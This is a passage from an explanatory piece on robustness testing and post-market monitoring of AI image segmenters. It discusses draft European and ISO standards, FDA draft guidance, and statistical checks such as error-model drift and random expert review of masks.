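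The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. The Serbian standards institute's record of it, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), lists 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period. The draft's stated scope covers "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for AI systems of every kind, and a method for adapting them to particular applications.

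The older ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues describe its three groups of methods. Statistical methods measure how much performance drops compared with an unaltered reference set, formal methods provide mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Most tests with simulated measurement error are statistical, while having doctors grade altered outlines would be an empirical method.

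Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Act and the existing standards leave the most important choices to the company, because neither specifies which aspect of performance a test should check for stability or which changes it should withstand. They compare two networks that detect disease in medical images. The developers of one tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, and those of the other used X-rays from a different country. Both groups could call their network robust, although neither tested for the kind of change the other did. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want separate standards for each field, with a list of relevant perturbations and a shared, regularly updated collection of good practice.

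General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, as Tamponi and colleagues accept. No committee could list the plausible errors of every scanner, satellite and factory camera. But a general standard could fill much of the gap without naming specific perturbations, by requiring companies to state their error model and the evidence for it, set the limit for failure before testing, and report the number of independent cases. The final text of prEN 18229-2 may be more specific than its scope suggests.

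The US FDA's draft guidance of 7 January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation". It includes chapters on validation and on monitoring performance in use, and refers makers to a separate guidance on quantitative imaging, which is relevant to segmenters that measure volumes.

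The FDA put the final version of the guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it had become a top priority for the following 12 months. Even when final, the guidance will only make recommendations, and companies may use other methods that satisfy the law. The draft encourages makers to discuss their plans with the agency early, which would be a good time to agree on an error model.

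### What monitoring in use must supply

The five premises can become false after a test, for instance when a hospital replaces a scanner or starts to treat different patients. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market, and the European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. For a segmenter, a useful plan would record the following:

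| Record | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Offset, tilt, pixel size or prompt error of each image | Whether errors still have the sizes and combinations in the error model |
| Instrument, settings and type of case | Whether the images still resemble the test set |
| Expert review of randomly chosen masks | How often the segmenter really fails |
| Date and instrument of each failure | Whether failures come in clusters |
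| Version of the segmenter | Which tests apply to it |

The first row is the easiest to check, because measuring an input error usually doesn't require a reference mask. Suppose an agency that tested its segmenter with Sentinel-2A's frequencies starts to receive images from Sentinel-2B. Among 200 images, it would expect 14 offsets above one pixel, with a standard deviation of 3.6, but it would find about 24, which is a clear warning that the frequencies have changed. It could then update the expected failure rate by changing the weights.

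A hospital that checks 50 randomly chosen masks a month needs six months to reach 299, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% if none of them fail. The scanner or its software may change during that time, so the hospital should also review extra masks after any such change.

The masks to review have to be chosen at random. Doctors' corrections are easier to collect, but they include only the failures that someone noticed. If doctors notice 60% of failures and correct 12 outlines in 1,000, the true failure rate is 2%, not 1.2%. A small tumour missing from an empty mask is especially easy to overlook, because there is no outline on the screen to correct. Reviewing only the masks with the highest model uncertainty can also miss failures, because a network can assign low uncertainty to a mask that omits a tumour hidden by blur.

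Even a careful review of randomly chosen masks won't reveal a wrong pixel size in the header, because the error distorts the volume but not the fit of the outline. To catch it, the hospital has to regularly scan an object of known size and measure it with the same software it uses for patients.
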